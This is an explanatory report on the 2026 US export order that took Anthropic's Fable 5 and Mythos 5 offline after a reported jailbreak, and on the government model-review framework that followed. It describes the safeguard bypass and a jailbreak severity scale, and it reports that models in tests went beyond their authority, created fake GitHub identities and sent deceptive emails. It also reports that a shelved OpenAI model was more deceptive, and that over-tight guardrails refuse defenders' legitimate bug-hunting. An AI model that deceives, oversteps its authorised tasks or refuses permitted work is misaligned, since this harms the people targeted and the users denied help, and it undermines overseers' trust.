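On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

Officials already had doubts about the vetting. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean carrier that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* puts the company's 2024 revenue from China at only about $1.9 million, although its parent group has large interests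 there. SK Telecom denied any such ties. Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the White House asked, but this did not repair the damage to trust. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The government nevertheless let the launch go ahead. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with officials and received their approval (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Other sources said officials had told Anthropic the release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order on reviewing new models (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

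### Eighteen days

Within days, Amazon researchers who were stress-testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

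The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Officials also told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed them off and said Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

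Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and talked with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5 (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). The government therefore restored the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it trusted a list of named users more than it trusted a filter. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and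 Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Is-informed letters

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by adding it to a published list. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once. The government has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

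Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

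Section 744.22 is a poor fit for the order. It concerns a defined group of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. He also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice steps that section 4817 requires (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That answer is reasonable for an ordinary is-informed letter but, if the members read the statute correctly, less convincing for an interim control on an emerging technology.

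### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule covers a Canadian engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card.

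The hard question is what counts as releasing a model. The answer depends on what the foreign person receives:

| Event | What the person receives | Case for calling it an export |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to an office in Toronto | The whole model | Strong |
| An engineer on a work visa opens the weights in San Francisco | The whole model | Strong, as a deemed export |
| The same engineer asks Fable 5 to summarise a report | A few paragraphs of text | Weak |
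| A customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 for working attack code and gets it | Possibly controlled information | Arguable |

Most of Anthropic's foreign customers used the model in roughly the way the third row describes. They never saw the weights, and the model stayed on servers they could not inspect. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and according to Mayer Brown, those opinions are still on the BIS website. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code.

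In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests the House thought BIS lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about what existing law covers.

The government could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But distillation takes many questions, so the argument supports limiting bulk use more than it supports barring one Canadian from getting a summary.

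In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might therefore count as technology, and Anthropic releases the models' answers to its users. This argument would justify blocking the dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all answers only if nobody could trust Anthropic's filters, so the legal question depends on the factual dispute about the safeguards.

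Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on whether a reply to a prompt is an export.

### A bypass, or what the bypass yields

Both sides were setting a threshold for when a flaw in a safeguard should take a product off the market. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the government. On this view, the threshold depends on the ability behind the safeguard, and if someone demonstrates a way to bypass the safeguard, the government should act before finding out how far the bypass goes.

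Anthropic looked at what the bypass had actually produced. It held that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling a product over one of them would stop every lab from releasing new models. It later tested Amazon's examples on other models, and reported the results in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.
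- In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic named could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its own.

The result for Kimi is awkward for an order meant to keep abilities away from Chinese intelligence, which can already use a Chinese model.

Anthropic also explained why a bypass might mean little. It deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless along with the dangerous ones. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and says that Amazon's researchers got into the margin but never reached the dangerous abilities beyond it. An official could accept this and still worry that the classifiers had let through requests they were set to block.

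Anthropic's comparison only partly answers the most important question, which is whether the bypass would have worked on something more harmful. The company tested whether other models could reproduce the flaws described in Amazon's report, but not what a determined attacker might have gone on to find with Fable 5. Tests of the safeguards as a whole are more useful here. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British testing institute and private firms attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

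CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that assessing such risks was CAISI's job. The order is hard to defend on technical grounds if CAISI already held this view on 12 June, and if it reached the view only later, the department acted before its own experts had finished. CAISI's reported assessment contradicts the idea that Fable 5 was unprotected, though even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a very dangerous model.

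Some officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls that standard unattainable in practice, and most security experts seem to agree. If the government had insisted on it, Fable 5 would still be off the market.

### Scoring the reported case

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which it was developing with Project Glasswing partners including Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four factors and adds the scores.

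The published facts about the Amazon case suggest roughly these scores:

| Factor | What it measures | Reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Low to middling: several flaws, but one attack demonstration |
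| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into a real attack | Low |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | High: it was simple, and the press soon described it |

The low score for weaponisation comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report. Willison (2026) quotes her as writing that the researchers needed a multistep, manual process to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs.

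Under the rules, a zero for capability gain makes the case CJS-0, whatever it scores on the other three factors. An official who gave it even one point for capability gain would have to count those factors too, including the high score for discoverability, so the dispute is almost entirely about the capability gain score.

The scale is therefore not neutral, because Anthropic drafted it after the dispute and its first rule settles the dispute in Anthropic's favour. Still, the rule makes sense, because blocking one model does little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The 2025 export rule on model weights made a similar exemption.

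But a score that measures danger against what is already available falls as the available tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw then, before any tool could find it, would have scored high, but the same answer from the same model would score zero today. As labs release stronger models, each new jailbreak will look less serious by comparison, even if the total danger is rising. A government responsible for the total danger has reason to want a second measure that does not depend on what is already available.

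The draft allows for some of this by letting assessors raise a score, though never lower it. They may raise it if, for example, a jailbreak has no quick fix or produces a single very damaging discovery in widely used software.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. However, Anthropic's monitoring is partly meant to notice people who keep trying, and the company says that what does get through is too vague to help an attacker.

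The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the fix probably did little to hinder attackers. It mainly closed a gap that officials had seen. Moussouris objects that such "trigger-happy guardrails" harm defenders, because the bugs remain when a model refuses to look for them.

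Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will work beside them.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell officials about them, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
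3. It will set up teams for joint research on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
4. It will work with the government and other labs towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls described the bargain in firmer terms. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commitments are voluntary on paper, but he added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its word.

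### Who gave way

The government conceded on the product. It had wanted Fable 5 off the market, but it let the model return worldwide with one new classifier. It also dropped its reported demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass and lifted the restriction on foreigners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judges that this put the market back roughly where it had been.

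Anthropic gave way on the process by building a filter against behaviour it considered harmless, accepting the extra false alarms, and promising officials a look at future models. It had reportedly refused earlier requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). No statute requires a lab to get a model approved before selling it to Americans. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

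This was only a partial defeat for Anthropic, which had asked for something similar. Earlier in June, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, provided the law protects companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic accepted much of that government role without getting the protections.

### Political leverage or justified speed

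Many people in the industry saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth welcomed it and wrote that it proved he was right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed out that the same administration had weakened other export controls and asked whether hostility to Anthropic lay behind this one, according to CyberScoop. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy under Biden, complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them reach China (Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*).

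David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute, and some of the evidence supports him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors. Officials had let the launch go ahead three days earlier, when an objection would have been easier. The published settlement covers testing and safeguards but not autonomous weapons or surveillance, so the order did not win the dispute for the Pentagon, if that was its purpose.

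The government also had a serious case for acting fast. Nobody can undo an attack on a bank, so even a low chance that a bypass had opened the full abilities of Mythos to the public would have justified a few days offline, after which the company could restore access. Anthropic had made this argument easier to make by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, though a harsh critic of the order, repeats in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

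The need to act quickly justifies a short pause, but it doesn't explain why the pause lasted 18 days, or why officials reportedly told Anthropic so little when an early exchange of technical evidence might have resolved much of the dispute. It also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use and which had no comparable public safeguards to bypass.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the order. If the White House did suspect this, it withheld its strongest reason for the order from Anthropic, the company best placed to check whether the group had access.

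Most plausibly, officials were genuinely alarmed, and the earlier quarrels made them less willing to trust Anthropic's reassurances. The order did give the government leverage, but mainly to secure a say over future releases. The administration might have discussed the matter at greater length with a lab it was on better terms with.

### Foreign customers and allies

Foreigners lost the most access, though they had no part in the dispute. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss hurt allies' cyber capabilities. The order also covered the British testing institute, which had helped check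 Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

The partial approval of 26 June helped only American institutions and their foreign employees. When the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again. An ordinary customer in Seoul could therefore use Fable 5 before a Korean or European infrastructure operator could resume searching its own systems with the stronger Mythos 5. No public evidence shows that attackers exploited the gap.

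The shutdown also changed how some governments thought about depending on American AI. At the G7 summit in France, held while the models were offline, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced systems. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between participating countries and the rest. Amodei, who attended the summit, urged governments not to splinter over AI rules. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Foreign companies that can't wait for that have alternatives such as Chinese models with downloadable weights.

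## Government review before release, June to December 2026

The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 with an export order on 12 June, ten days after President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, so officials did not yet have the classified test or the procedure it called for. The export order affected how labs saw the voluntary system for the rest of the year. Within days, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested that the export order might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

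### The order of 2 June, step by step

Trump pulled an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American labs in competition with Chinese rivals, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, while the order he signed asks for up to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the cut as a compromise between officials worried about hacking and others more sympathetic to the industry.

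The section on new models works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, build a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House advisers and CISA.
3. A developer may ask officials whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
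4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A lab that disagrees can't check the threshold, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The NSA also wants to use models that hack well in its own work, so it has an interest in seeing them early whether or not they are dangerous.

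The 30-day review period comes before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If a lab hands over a finished model on 1 September, officials may keep it to themselves until 1 October. If the partners then have it for two weeks, the public gets it in mid-October, more than six weeks after the lab finished it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. That is true if a lab can run its own final tests during the same 30 days, but in August officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, which leaves less testing to do during the review.

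The licensing clause also limits only its own section of the order. Another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, including export control, so the Commerce Department didn't breach the order when it restricted Anthropic's models. Under a third clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab that felt coerced couldn't sue on the basis of the licensing clause.

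### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first lab affected. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned to open it to everyone. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release, The Information reported. The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the export order on Anthropic, also called Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

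The preview began on 26 June with around 20 partners. Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected terms that strict, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and as the best path to a wider release, but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad (Cybersecurity Dive). Critics had made the same complaint about Anthropic when it chose the 40 organisations that could use Mythos. OpenAI also limits access to its cybersecurity model, through a programme called Daybreak, so it probably objected less to restricting a powerful model than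 to letting officials choose the customers.

DW reported that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the software flaws such models find. A short hold made some sense while the government was still building its tests. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

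In mid-July CNBC reported that the government was still deciding which companies could have the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both statements can be true if officials approve the early customers and formally leave the launch date to the company, though the difference is small for a company waiting to launch.

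### The unpublished framework

The national cyber director's office reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider). Officials finished it on about 31 July and reviewed it at the White House on 4 August with staff from those companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it, and companies they had not invited had to guess what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

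People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two criteria. Officials from several agencies would run the review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

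The limit on employee access goes further than a test of hacking ability requires. Labs use unreleased models internally, often to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI missed this internal use. The limit might make theft or an accident inside the lab less likely, but it could also keep the lab's safety testers away from the model when they are needed, unless the framework makes an exception for them.

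The exemption for open models divides opinion. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is a voluntary arrangement with American labs and would not cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Some American makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Officials told the industry that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

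Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In its filing, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it argued that the June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its list:

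- A seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the system.
- 28 emails and letters to labs, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early.

The government's lawyers said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That may be true of the partner list, which would tell foreign spies which companies hold an unreleased model. The claim is harder to believe about the framework, because officials had already gone through it with a roomful of company staff. The refusal also leaves the public without any document that explains the system's legal basis.

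### Whether this is licensing in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Conner argues that the export order was an implicit threat that made every later request hard to refuse. Critics on the right agree in part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than anything Biden did.

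A licence normally has four parts, and the system has some of them:

| Part of a licence | Under the June order | In practice since June |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Not required | OpenAI waited for a green light, and officials cleared its early customers |
| Published criteria | None, and the threshold is classified | Officials have withheld the framework |
| A penalty for going ahead without permission | None | Commerce shut off Anthropic's models and could do so again |
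| A way to appeal | None | None known |

By this comparison, the system gives officials much of the power of a licensing authority without the published rules and appeals that normally limit that power.

How voluntary it is depends on what a developer risks by declining. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought it would be risky to skip the review, particularly if someone found a safety problem afterwards. A rough calculation shows why. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 12 days, and Anthropic's models were under the export order for 18. If each day of delay costs a lab *a* and each day of shutdown costs it *b*, refusing pays only when the chance of a shutdown is below

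12*a* ÷ 18*b*.

If a day of delay for review costs a lab the same as a day of shutdown after release, the lab should refuse review unless it thinks a shutdown is at least 67 per cent likely. But a shutdown is probably worse, since it breaks products that customers have already built on the model. If it costs five times as much a day, the break-even chance falls to about 13 per cent. At those odds, a lab could have reason to cooperate even if it didn't think officials were vindictive. This calculation leaves out government contracts, which a lab might also lose, and the possibility that the review finds something the lab would want to know.

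The threat has weak legal support. Just Security argues that the administration could not have made review mandatory without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, supports that view. Export law applies only to foreigners, so a lab that could reliably check its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans during a ban. The First Amendment may also limit the government's power. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. If *Bernstein* is a guide, these would include clear standards and prompt review by a judge.

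A lab might therefore win in court, but it would have to go without sales while it waited. Anthropic chose to negotiate in June, and no lab is publicly known to have refused a review since.

Defenders of the system reply that the government needs to know about a powerful hacking tool before criminals get it, and that the NSA can test for things that labs can't. Sacks wrote in June that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models that mark a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not to routine updates. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for treating AI as a security matter without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. But Stout also warned, in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, that classified benchmarks could turn the process into gatekeeping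 that favours established companies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the dangers. These gaps are a real weakness of the system as written, but relying more on pressure to close them would make it harder for the system's defenders to call it voluntary.

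Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and asks Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and judicial review. The strongest part of the argument is that under secret rules, an administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, and nobody outside would know. There is no evidence that this has happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) adds that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen the framework, or whether a lab under review may share its model with another government. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, which tests models itself.

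On the evidence so far, "licensing" fairly describes what the three leading labs face when they build a model with new hacking abilities, but not the position of a company that publishes its weights or is well behind the leaders.

### Threats the order leaves to the labs

The June order covers only the danger that somebody will use a model to attack computers. Its benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order requires no test for deception, resistance to correction, or help with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against outside threats. The order also gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that had been testing models for a wider range of dangers. Axios reported that officials told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while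 the White House worked on the order. The "national security risks" in the August framework might include other dangers, but outsiders cannot tell.

The NSA's threshold measures how well a model can hack, which doesn't show how it will behave. A weaker model that lies about its work would not be reviewed, even though a superb hacker that does only what its user asks would be. The lack of a behaviour test also matters for models that did go through government review. Nolan reports that in July the British testing institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in which models targeted real people and organisations during hacking tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

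The institute had turned off key cyber safeguards and given the models internet access, so ordinary customers would have been less exposed. But the US government had lifted its restrictions on both models within the previous few weeks. It had asked what foreign hackers might do with the models, which is a different question from what the models might do unprompted.

The government can defend the narrow scope. Officials have to justify any interference with a private product, and hacking ability is easier to measure than honesty. The labs also know more about how their models misbehave. But this leaves each company to decide for itself how much deception or disobedience is too much.

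### Two labs apply stricter rules than the state

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

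There is no public sign that the government asked for this, and nothing in the June order would have required it. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The case shows that a lab's own rule can stop a product, but it was a fairly easy test of self-regulation because customers don't want an agent that deceives them either. A company's safety rules will not always match its commercial interest so closely.

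On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and that it would delay training its next model. Misuse by hackers is the danger the June order addresses, so on this threat the lab was stricter than the government. Anthropic had resisted officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn over its safeguards in June, but by November it was holding back models for the same reason, and no official was known to be asking it to.

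The pause doesn't stop other labs from selling models with weaker filters, which is partly why Amodei used the same essay to ask for legislation.

### The proposals of November

Amodei proposed that Congress require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block training it found too risky, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

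On the same day, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their plan would depend on an agreement among competitors, whereas Amodei's would rest on a statute giving the government the power to refuse. An agreement is quicker to make than a statute but easier to leave, and it could raise antitrust questions if the labs agreed to hold back products.

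Their plan also needs a way to measure how capable a model is, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a language model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

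Perplexity takes little compute to measure and applies to any model that predicts text. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Labs also improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a cap on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning. If the cap didn't track danger, it would slow the labs without protecting anyone. Kaplan still offered to work with OpenAI on a measure.

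### Sacks and regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit, usually by making life harder for smaller rivals. The worry has substance. If outside testing and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a challenger with $100 million would spend 20%. Rules that apply only to frontier labs would spare the challenger at first, but would reach it just as it began to compete seriously.

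But the plan's wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model can help build its successor would set back the leading labs most, because they have the strongest models. Anthropic's own pause is also setting it back now, but not its rivals.

The objection about capture also applies to the system that Sacks defended in June. Three leading labs edited the framework together, a small group of companies heard it explained, and everyone else has to guess at the rules. Capture is easier under an unpublished framework than through an act of Congress, which would at least require a public text and a vote and give smaller labs a chance to lobby against it.

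### Congress and the White House

Members of Congress have introduced several bills, but none appears to have become law by early December. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Conner describes both that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problem. Several senators have written to the administration asking about the voluntary framework. In early December, according to the Washington Sun, lawmakers were considering tighter controls on AI chip exports in the annual defence bill, a measure aimed at China rather than at what American labs release.

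Trump has changed his tone more than his policy. In September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This keeps the subject with the security agencies, while Trahan wants to move it away from them. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. On 30 November Amodei asked for a law that would let the US government block a lab's training. The bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
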